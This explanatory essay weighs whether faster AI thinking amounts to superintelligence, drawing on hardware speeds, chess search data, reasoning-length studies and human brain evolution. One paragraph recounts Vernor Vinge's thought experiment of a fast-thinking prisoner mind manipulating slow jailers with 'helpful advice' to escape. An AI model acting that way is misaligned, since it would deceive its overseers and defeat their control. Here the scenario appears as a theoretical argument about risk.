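Several ways to speed up AI systems reduce the number of tokens. A programming language designed for AI could have very large standard libraries and a vocabulary in which one token stands for a long stretch of code. Developers could also train models to reason in fewer words, or in their internal activations instead of written text. Other methods reduce the steps per token, such as merging several layers into one wide layer or letting the model stop early when a token is easy. The rest make each step faster, through stronger cooling and higher clock rates, chips with one model's weights built permanently into the circuits, or computing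 with light.

A system can also hide delay by working ahead. While a person is deciding how to answer a question, the system can plan for each likely reply.

Gwern would not be surprised if these methods together cut the 1.5-second programming task to 10 milliseconds, another factor of 150. That is a guess, and the gains may not multiply, since a model that already reasons in very few tokens has less to gain from shorter phrasing. Some of the methods would also make the model worse, so Gwern suggests running ten fast copies in parallel and using another to pick the best result. He doubts that anyone would need complicated programs within milliseconds.

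### Bigger models are usually slower

A model with more layers has more steps to run in sequence, and one with more weights has more data to move, so each token takes longer to produce. Erdil pointed out that developers could speed up any model by removing layers if they accepted worse answers, and that GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than the larger and more capable GPT-4.

Two Llama models on Cerebras chips illustrate this. The larger one has 405 billion weights, almost six times as many as the 70-billion version, but Cerebras ran it at 969 tokens per second, only about a third slower than Gwern's example. The smaller model has 80 layers and the larger has 126. Both take just over eight microseconds per layer, so the delay grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of layers. This may be partly luck, since the two runs weren't designed as a controlled comparison, but it fits Erdil's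 account, in which widening a layer adds mostly parallel work while adding a layer adds waiting time.

Designers can also add weights without using all of them for every token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, but it is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It therefore runs slightly faster than the 405-billion-weight Llama, which uses all its weights for every token.

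The trade-off between speed and capability appears across the market. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, lists Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 as the fastest and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 as the most capable, with no overlap between the leading groups. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) describes the choice between speed and intelligence as one that developers have always faced, and promises to end it. But better hardware speeds up smaller models too. The same chips that run Sol at 750 tokens per second run smaller models at up to 3,000, so anyone who wants the fastest response still has to give up some ability.

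Model size matters for the speed argument because developers have so far used much of their progress in hardware to build larger models. If the first AI to match people at most work is also the largest that anyone can afford to run, it will be among the slowest models at the time. A smaller model of equal ability may later run much faster.

### Against the speed of people

People speak English at about 150 words per minute and read silently at about 240. A token is usually counted as about three-quarters of a word, so these rates come to about 3 and 5 tokens per second. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning is about 7,500 words, which would take a person 50 minutes to say aloud. A model writes it 15 times faster than a person could say it at 50 tokens per second, and 450 times faster at 1,500.

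Erdil called 50 tokens per second not too far from human reading speed, though it is about nine times as fast. In the discussion under his post, he estimated that the model writes roughly 20 words per second, compared with one for a person typing quickly. He said computers are at least ten billion times as fast as people at multiplying 32-bit numbers. He thought the difference between these two ratios should bother anyone who expected AI to be "far far faster" at everything.

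In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared human activities by how many bits of information a person's behaviour expresses per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes per second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which of about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in, which amounts to 65 bits. The fastest do this in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests, and settled on about 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general, although the senses take in roughly a billion bits per second.

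By the same measure, a model that writes 50 four-letter tokens per second produces about 200 bits per second, 20 times the human rate. At 750 tokens per second, it produces 300 times the human rate.

*The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), by the movement neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, argues that the 10-bit estimate leaves out the constant adjustments that keep a body upright and moving. That objection matters less for a comparison with language models, which have no body to balance. A more serious problem is that bits of output don't measure thought. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves expresses about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but may have thought harder than any typist. Models can also produce pages of text that bring them no closer to an answer. A comparison of thinking speed should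 therefore measure how long people and models take to solve problems that both can solve.

### Time to finish a whole task

One commenter under Erdil's post claimed that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Erdil gave chess as a counterexample. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers at the time could reach that level only with far more thinking time than a grandmaster needed. Computers have since improved, and chess programs now beat everyone at ordinary speeds.

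Language models can be slow in the same way, because developers get better answers by letting them write more before they answer. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, the most capable model in its ranking, took almost four minutes to produce the first token of its answer. At 103 tokens per second, that is enough time for about 24,000 tokens of reasoning. The model took 44 minutes per task on the firm's tests, while the median for comparable models was 13 minutes. It also wrote nearly four times as many tokens as the median model, which explains the extra time without slower chips.

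GitLab, a company that makes software-development tools, compared two OpenAI models on the same programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra took 43.4% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol on a typical run and used 42.7% fewer tokens, so nearly all of the time saved came from writing less. But Astra solved only 63.3% of the tasks, against 76.7% for Sol. If testing catches the failures and a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, Astra takes about 31% less time per solved task. Its lead shrinks further if an engineer has to read each failed attempt.

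Generating tokens faster speeds up a whole task by a smaller factor, because an AI agent also has to run programs, open files and wait for websites. Cerebras timed Sol on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal and financial documents. The Ultrafast version finished them 5.6 times faster than the standard version, and it finished questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, 6.9 times faster. If it generated tokens 14 times faster and nothing else changed, the 5.6-fold speed-up implies that about 12% of the original time was spent on things other than generating tokens. Even if tokens were instant, that 12% would limit the speed-up to less than ninefold.

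Some users report larger gains. OpenAI says Ultrafast cut the time its engineers take to investigate system failures from hours to minutes. The engineers also use it to follow several possible causes at once, so the gain includes higher throughput as well as faster serial speed.

Large projects also take longer to finish than their code takes to write. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes supervising Claude as it moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. At ten tokens per line, a single model writing 50 tokens per second could write that much code in about 30 hours. The project took nearly nine times as long, even though Claude can work on many parts of a program at once. No human team did the same job for comparison, but a programmer who translated and debugged 500 lines every day would need almost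 three years, about a hundred times as long as the project took.

A systematic comparison gives a similar ratio, and then shows how much of it can disappear. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study that introduced *GDPval*, had experienced professionals do the benchmark's tasks, which took them 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, at around four and a half minutes. But graders thought its work as good as the professional's, or better, only about 39% of the time, and a professional needed 109 minutes to check a result. If someone checks each attempt and asks for another until one is good enough, the expected time is

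(model time + checking time) ÷ success rate = (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes.

Once checking and failed attempts are counted, the model's 90-fold speed advantage falls to 1.4-fold. Running the model 5.6 times faster, as Cerebras did with Sol, would barely change that, because it saves less than four minutes per attempt. Raising the success rate to 80% at the old speed would make the process nearly three times faster than a professional working alone. Models have become much more reliable since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. But as long as a person spends 109 minutes checking every result, even a flawless model that answered instantly would be less than four times as fast as the professional.

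## What extra speed can and cannot do for intelligence

A machine that thought exactly as a person does, only faster, would reach conclusions sooner, but they might be no better than the person's. Bostrom calls such a machine a speed superintelligence. He also describes a quality superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines as a system at least as fast as a human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Its advantage over people would resemble the one people have over other animals.

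The last premise of the speed argument, that a much faster mind would out-think people, requires speed to make up for any lack of quality. Bostrom believes it could do so indirectly, because a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one. In his terms, which *Superintelligence 5* adopts, fast minds and better minds differ in "direct reach", the tasks they can do as they are, but have the same "indirect reach", which includes what they could do by first designing other minds. This is plausible for a mind that starts at human level, but one well below it might never manage the first improvement, however long it had.

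### Dogs and chimpanzees

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He added that it might do more if someone cleverly rewired it first. He called a human-level mind that was merely faster "weak superhumanity" and thought that "strong" superhumanity, which would be better and not just faster, would be profoundly different.

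Vinge still thought a mind that was only faster than a human's could be dangerous. He imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the jailers' time. Over several years of thinking, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used the example of a dog to argue against predictions of runaway AI progress. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), he argued that no increase in speed would let a dog beat a decent human at chess. This seems right, since a dog doesn't know it is playing a game and would never begin to calculate a move. But the speed argument starts from a machine that already thinks as well as a human, and the example shows only that speed alone can't produce thinking of that quality.

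Cannell, who has said that speed is probably the largest single impact of digital minds, had recommended spending a fixed supply of computing power on smaller, faster models. A commenter objected that one human would obviously do far better at science and technology than a crowd of chimpanzees working together at enormous speed. If so, one artificial brain three times the size of a human's might do far better than many fast brains of ordinary size. Cannell replied that humans pulled ahead mainly because language let them learn from one another, and that making brains bigger still would not automatically bring another change of that importance.

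### What more steps can do

Speed helps any method that gives better results with more steps. A faster mind can try more options, check its work more often and fit more practice into a day. At 1,000 times human speed, a year's practice takes less than nine hours, as long as the mind doesn't have to wait for anything in the outside world.

Speed can also make up for an inefficient method. A machine a thousand times faster than a person could use a method that takes a hundred times as many steps and still finish ten times sooner.

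In principle, extra speed can do a great deal, because anyone with unlimited paper and time could carry out by hand every program a computer can run. Yudkowsky argues that minds still differ in more than speed and memory, since a person who can't grasp linear algebra could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann in this way and still not grasp it. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks. The ant might in some sense come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and someone would have to show the ant how to use them.

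If the answers are right, it may not matter in practice where the understanding is. The need for instructions is a more serious problem. A dog with a faster brain could carry out plenty of steps, but it would still have no program for using them to play chess.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter points out that many AI programs are "anytime algorithms", which give better answers the longer they run. On well-defined problems such as planning a route, some of them would reach the best possible answer with unlimited computing power. On more realistic problems that involve learning, their answers usually stop improving before they are the best possible.

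### Speed explosions

An early mathematical model of machines that speed up their own progress comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that computer scientists were doubling the computing power a dollar could buy every four years, and that a community twice as large would do it in two. In his equations, c is the size of the community, including artificial researchers, and starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers:

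dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

According to the first equation, the same money adds more researchers as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Together they give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The c² makes growth faster than exponential, and c reaches infinity in a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price (R = 0.1), this takes about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortens the time to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to only 21.5 years.

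Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations would stop being valid, but he thought it very likely that growth in those 11 years would be at least a hundredfold. Even that forecast depends on his assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress.

Hutter quotes a simpler version of the argument, which Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. If computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to play much part. Clock rates had stalled, and he thought an AI would improve its algorithms or spread to existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

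In both models, the amount of computing explodes. Hutter calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. To show how the two can differ, he imagines a society of simulated people in a simulated world. If someone runs the whole simulation 1,000 times faster, its inhabitants notice no change within it, because their sunsets and their friends' replies speed up as much as their thoughts. If they can see outside, the real world appears to slow down, with one of its minutes lasting almost 17 hours of their time. People in the real world would seem slower to them but no less intelligent.

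Hutter's example shows that speed is an advantage only relative to something slower. People outside the sped-up society would see a century of its inventions arrive in about five weeks, and would soon be unable to follow what was happening.

Hutter also considers speeding up a mind but not its surroundings. The mind can then think longer about each thing it observes, which should improve its decisions, but it gets less new information per hour of its own thinking. A doctor who thinks 1,000 times faster can plan for every possible result of a blood test before it comes back, but can't work out which result it will be. Sandberg (2018), in a study of what faster computing is good for, warns that fast decisions may be no better than slow ones if they rest on little data.

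### Speed against numbers

More thinking per day can come from faster minds or from more minds. Yudkowsky argued in a 2013 paper that faster minds are worth more, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented jet planes at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and Intel did not try to halve the time between chip generations by hiring twice as many researchers.

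Computers can carry out very long sequences of events in a short time. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A 2013 processor could complete a hundred times that many operations in sequence in one day, although, as Yudkowsky says, a single multiplication is a rather simple event.

Yudkowsky's example of how badly people combine their thinking is a 1999 chess game between Kasparov and the rest of the world, played over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with several young chess stars to guide them. The team played far better than any member could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, and added a note that this substantially weakens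 the evidence.

He also thinks that science benefits much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If they are right, the figures are weak evidence that faster scientists would achieve more than additional ones, since one very fast scientist would also run out of easy discoveries.

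Yudkowsky blames part of the problem on speech, which is a slow way to share thoughts. Solomonoff made the same point in an afterthought to his paper, recommending "two experts in the same head" over two in the same room.

Parallel searches in a chess program can share information much more fully than people can. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the developers of the chess program Stockfish, describes two matches against a copy of Stockfish running on a single processor thread. A copy given eight times as much time scored 77.8% of the points. Another copy, which had the normal time but searched on eight threads with shared memory, scored 73.7%. These scores correspond to leads of 218 and 179 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so the gain from running in parallel was about 82% of the gain from running longer. Chess search is easier to divide up than most science,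 but the result suggests that AI systems able to share memory could lose much less efficiency than people do when they work in large groups.

Yudkowsky concluded that faster hardware would probably not be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion. He still expected extremely fast thinking to arrive at some point, perhaps in one large jump as better algorithms removed unnecessary steps.

### How far ahead a faster search can see

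Suppose a planner has ten options at every step and examines every possible sequence. There are ten sequences of one step, 100 of two steps and a million of six. If the planner can examine a million sequences in the time available, it sees six steps ahead. A planner a million times faster can examine a trillion, which takes it only to 12 steps. In general,

extra steps = log(speed-up) ÷ log(options per step).

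With ten options at each step, a millionfold speed-up lets a planner look six steps further ahead, however far it could look before. If the planner can tell which options to ignore and has only two left to consider at each step, the same speed-up adds about 20 steps.

Good chess programs skip nearly all possible lines of play. Stockfish 17 examined about 943,000 positions to search 22 half-moves deep from the start of a game, and 423 million to search 50 deep. The extra 28 half-moves therefore required about 450 times as many positions. A planner that examined all ten options at every step would have needed 10²⁸ times as many to look 28 steps further ahead.

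Newer versions of Stockfish also need to search far fewer positions than older ones to reach the same depth. Stockfish 10 needed 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49. Depth is an imperfect measure, because a program cuts short the lines it rates as unpromising and may miss a good move. Matches between versions are a fairer test. In very fast games, with ten seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. When the time limits were six times as long, it needed about 16 times as much time as Stockfish 17. Extra speed could still make up for the worse program, but that program needed a larger speed advantage when both had more time.

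The writer Ramez Naam has argued against a sudden takeoff on the grounds that designing a mind gets steeply harder as its intelligence increases. He calculated that if the difficulty grows with the square of the mind's intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its whole design team could only design one 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get one just as intelligent. Gwern also notes that Naam holds the amount of computing fixed, although a capable AI could obtain more.

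Many problems also become much easier when a nearly perfect answer will do. Finding the shortest route through many cities is hard, and the largest case Gwern cites with an exact solution has 85,900 cities. But researchers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

Small advantages can then have large effects in a contest. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's highest Elo rating, 2882, with the 3358 of the program Komodo in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

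1 ÷ (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If no games are drawn, a player who wins 94% of games wins about 99.8% of five-game matches. A lead of 476 points is already large, but repeated games magnify it. Gwern is right that steep computing requirements don't rule out decisive victories over a rival. Those requirements matter more where there is no rival to beat, as in weather forecasting. A forecaster who can see slightly further ahead gets a slightly better forecast, and being ahead of other forecasters does not make the weather easier to predict.

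### What longer thinking has bought so far

In chess, extra time helps a lot at first and then less. In ten-second games, giving Stockfish eight times as long added about 393 Elo points, or 131 for each doubling. In one-minute games, the same advantage added 218 points, or 73 for each doubling. In *Doubling of time control*, a discussion among chess programmers, the first two doublings added 144 and 133 points. One contributor extrapolated to a level at which Komodo would draw every game against itself and extra time would no longer help.

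Draws also exaggerate the decline in Elo points gained per doubling of computing time. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a contributor tested the chess program Gaviota and found that the gain fell much less when he left out drawn games. But there is a real limit to what speed can add. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, where anyone who knows the best strategy plays perfectly and can't improve by thinking faster. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though no computer will probably ever calculate it in full.

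Language models show a similar pattern. Their accuracy often rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens they write while reasoning, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey that credits the finding to work from 2024. Each doubling of the reasoning adds about the same number of percentage points, up to a limit that depends on the task. If a doubling added three points, the 14-fold speed-up of GPT-5.6 Sol could add about 11 points with no extra waiting. A millionfold speed-up would allow 20 doublings, or 60 points, but most models would reach 100% or the task's limit before the last doubling.

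On some tasks, extra reasoning soon stops helping. *Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models on describing scenes in videos. Accuracy was much higher in the setting that averaged 366 tokens of reasoning than in the one that averaged 105, slightly higher again at 718, and a little lower at 1,021. Some of these settings used different versions of Gemini, so reasoning length may not explain all of the differences.

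More reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks "flip events", in which further reasoning changes a model's answer, and finds that the benefit of extra tokens shrinks and can turn negative. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes models that reach the right answer, then keep reasoning and replace it with a wrong one.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed questions to bring out this problem. In one set, they told a model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% of them right when it reasoned at length.

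DeepSeek R1 did much worse on the versions with five distractions, where its accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. In that experiment the model determined how long it reasoned, so difficulty with a question may have led to a longer answer. Its accuracy did not fall in this way when the researchers asked for longer reasoning. Claude's accuracy fell in both experiments, so its results are better evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors.

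Not every model had this weakness. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the fruit questions, and when the distractions were computer code, it did better if the researchers asked it to reason for longer. On ordinary arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not lower the models' scores. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since had time to train their models to avoid such mistakes.

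*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) suggests that this kind of training can succeed in models that answer questions about sound. Accuracy collapsed when an untrained model reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. When the training also penalised needless reasoning, accuracy reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, this takes less than a second, so a faster chip would deliver the same answer slightly sooner but no more accurately.

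## How fast human brains evolved and how fast computing grows

The evolutionary change behind the chimpanzee argument took millions of years. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013), a textbook chapter, puts the split between our ancestors and those of the other great apes at about six million years ago. *How Human Smarts Evolved*, published in SAPIENS, puts it at eight million. At 25 years per generation, six million years is 240,000 generations.

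### Brain size in the fossil record

Brains rarely fossilise, so palaeontologists measure the space inside the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) compiles average volumes for most known human relatives. The table shows a selection.

| Species | When it lived | Average volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | about 365 ml | 1 |
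| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million years ago | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.5 million years ago | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | from about 1.6 million years ago | 959 ml | 15 |
| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | until about 12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

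The earliest known member of the human line had a slightly smaller brain than today's chimpanzees, which average 405 ml. Its descendants gained only about 80 ml in the next three to four million years. Some of them were making stone tools before 2.8 million years ago, but their brains did not grow at the time or soon after. Nearly all the growth came in the last two million years, and some human relatives still had small brains long after it began. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived in Indonesia about 100,000 years ago, had a brain of 426 ml. Human brains have shrunk by about 11% since the Ice Age.

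In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022), the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years. He found that brain size grew by an average of 0.416 natural-log units per million years, a rate that doubles it about every 1.7 million years. The growth came in two spurts, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million years ago to the end of the Ice Age, and brain size hardly changed for most of the time before and between them.

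Other researchers see a more gradual process. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size and how closely the species were related. They found that brains grew within each species over time, and faster in later species, rather than jumping whenever a new species appeared. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of time scale, since growth looked steadier when Gingerich grouped the same skulls into longer intervals. Even the shorter of his two spurts lasted 500,000 years, or 20,000 generations, which is sudden only in geological terms.

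### A scaled-up primate brain

Volume is a rough guide to what a brain contains. In the early 2000s the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue in detergent. The cells break up but their nuclei survive, and each neuron has exactly one. A dye that sticks only to the nuclei of neurons distinguishes them from those of other cells.

Her counts showed that rodent and primate brains grow in different ways. According to SAPIENS, a capybara's brain is 190 times heavier than a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons, because rodent neurons get bigger as the brain grows. A macaque's brain is 11 times heavier than a marmoset's and has 10 times as many neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms.

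A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee and 33 billion in a gorilla, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* The human count is roughly what a primate brain of that size should have. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain and thinks the number of neurons, rather than the ratio of brain size to body size, explains human ability.

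An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's, but it has fewer neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and reasoning. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and the elephant may need them for its trunk. The elephant's cortex had only 5.6 billion neurons, while the human cortex has about 16 billion in half the mass.

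The elephant brain refuted an earlier version of the theory, in which Herculano-Houzel proposed that ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. By that measure, elephants should be far more capable than humans. The cortex-only version has some independent support from birds. Jays have small brains but densely packed neurons, and they do better on tests of self-control than some primates with brains five times larger. Whales are harder to explain, because in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number.

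The human figures are also inexact. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, cites three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the cortex, each with twofold differences between individuals. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) gives 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. By these counts, the human cortex has about 1.5 to 3.5 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's.

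A neuron count also leaves out how neurons connect. The anthropologist Ralph Holloway, in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, considers the reorganisation of the brain at least as important as its growth. The two may be hard to separate, because primate brains divide into more specialised areas as they get larger. A marmoset's cortex has about 170 areas, a macaque's 270 and a human's 360. If new areas come automatically with size, a bigger brain is also better organised, and the case that size matters is stronger than it would be from neuron counts alone.

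### Genes that enlarge the brain

In the embryo, progenitor cells multiply before they turn into neurons. Each extra round of division doubles the number of progenitors, so one or two extra rounds would be enough to triple the number of neurons. A much bigger brain can therefore result from a small genetic change.

Two genes found only in humans and their extinct relatives seem to work this way. ARHGAP11B began as an incomplete copy of another gene around five million years ago, and a later change to a single DNA letter gave its protein a new ending. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put it into mouse embryos. The embryos grew more progenitors, and some developed folds in the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice. In 2020 Huttner's group and colleagues in Japan reported that marmoset fetuses with the gene had a larger, more folded cortex.

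NOTCH2NL, which two groups described in 2018, keeps progenitors dividing for longer before they mature. Humans have three working versions of it. People missing the part of the chromosome that contains these versions tend to have small heads, and people with an extra copy of that part tend to have large ones. This suggests that NOTCH2NL affects brain size but doesn't prove it, because the same part of the chromosome also contains many copies of a DNA segment called DUF1220. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* argues that gaining more of those copies made monkey, ape and human brains larger.

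Evolution also changed the timing of development after birth. Human brains keep growing at the fast fetal rate into early infancy, and *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes this to altered activity in a few regulatory genes. Humans have a longer childhood than chimpanzees, which gives a growing brain more time to learn.

These experiments show that small genetic changes can enlarge a cortex, which supports the chimpanzee argument's premise about genes. None of them has made an animal think more like a human, and they don't settle whether the extra neurons account for human power over the world.

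### Why it took so long

The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, gives the pace of selection on a trait such as brain size:

R = h²S.

S is the amount by which the individuals who reproduce exceed their generation's average. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in the average. For brains to grow from 405 to 1,330 ml in 240,000 generations, R needs to be only 0.004 ml per generation. With a heritability of one half, parents' brains needed to be 0.008 ml larger than average, compared with a standard deviation of about 120 ml.

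Human brain size could have evolved much faster than it did. Gingerich infers that it typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is close to what biologists measure in living species. The net rate over three million years was only 0.00011 standard deviations per generation, more than a thousand times slower, because most changes cancelled each other out. If every change had been an increase, the brain would have tripled in size in about 1,800 years.

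That calculation relies on extrapolation, because nobody has measured the skulls of successive generations of early humans. The rate falls to 0.003 when Gingerich groups and smooths the data to remove noise. At that rate, tripling would take roughly 90,000 years of steady growth, still a small fraction of the time it actually took.

The demands of a larger brain are the most likely reason that human brains did not evolve faster. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012) lists, among common claims about the brain, that it uses about 20% of the body's energy although it makes up only 2% of its mass. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that the hours available each day for finding food limit the number of neurons in other apes, and that our ancestors may have escaped this limit. Herculano-Houzel has elsewhere credited cooking for the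 escape. Large heads also make birth more dangerous, and children with slowly maturing brains need years of care.

Yudkowsky infers from the late appearance of large brains that human ability comes mostly from better algorithms. The fossils support his premise that brain size can change quickly. But if bigger brains were useful all along and needed too much food, their late appearance is weak evidence about algorithms. Larger AI systems also need more resources, but companies can increase their spending on chips and electricity far faster than an ape can increase its diet.

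### How much selection can add to a genome

A new algorithm probably requires many coordinated genetic changes, and selection may be able to make only so many at once. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the price of replacing one version of a gene with a better one. Suppose a share p of a population has the better version, and everyone else has an extra chance s of dying before they reproduce. In the simplest case, where each individual has one copy of the gene,

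deaths per generation = s(1 − p), as a share of the population

increase in p per generation ≈ sp(1 − p).

Dividing the first by the second gives 1/p deaths for each unit of increase. Adding these up from a starting share p₀ to 1 gives a total of ln(1/p₀). The strength of selection, s, cancels out because stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but takes fewer generations. If one individual in 10,000 has the better version at the start, total deaths are 9.2 times the population size.

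Haldane accounted for genes coming in pairs and took 30 times the population as the typical number of deaths needed to replace one gene variant with another. If a species can sustain losing a tenth of each generation to this selection, each replacement takes 300 generations. Our ancestors could then have undergone about 800 replacements across the whole body in 240,000 generations.

Later biologists, including John Maynard Smith in the 1960s, objected that the replacements can happen at the same time. The death of one animal can remove several inferior genes and so help several better versions to spread. Many animals also die in every generation through competition for food or territory, and selection can influence which ones die without adding to the number of deaths.

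In 1995, Robert Worden expressed the limit on the speed of evolution in terms of information. If half of each generation survives to reproduce, selection contributes at most one bit of information per generation. Worden estimated that a species gains at most a few bits per generation and that its brain gains only a fraction of a bit. He concluded that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by no more than about 5 kilobytes of design information, or about a sixth of a bit per generation over 240,000 generations.

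The physicist David MacKay showed in a 2003 textbook that sex could greatly loosen this limit. Recombination brings good genes from different parents together in some children and bad genes together in others, so each death removes more bad genes. In his model, a genome with G relevant sites can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, or about 10,000 bits for 100 million sites. However, the model assumes that genes have separate effects that add up, which is unlikely for genes that build a brain.

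A few kilobytes could still change a brain greatly. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (Khan and Venkatesan, 2024) contrasts the genome's 3.2 billion DNA letters with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses. At two bits per letter, the genome can hold 800 megabytes. A list of which neurons each synapse connects would take hundreds of thousands of times more. The genome therefore has to store rules for growing a brain and letting it learn, and a small change to one rule can affect billions of neurons. If Worden's estimate is even roughly right, human evolution could have adjusted such rules but not produced an elaborate new design. This makes it more plausible that brain growth accounts for much of the change, though a small adjustment could also have improved how the brain learns.

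### Selection and gradient descent

Gradient descent gets much more detailed feedback than natural selection does. Selection acts on the number of an animal's surviving offspring, a single result that depends on thousands of genes and a good deal of luck. In training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates which way to adjust every weight, using about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Getting the same information by testing each weight separately would take a trillion runs for a model with a trillion weights.

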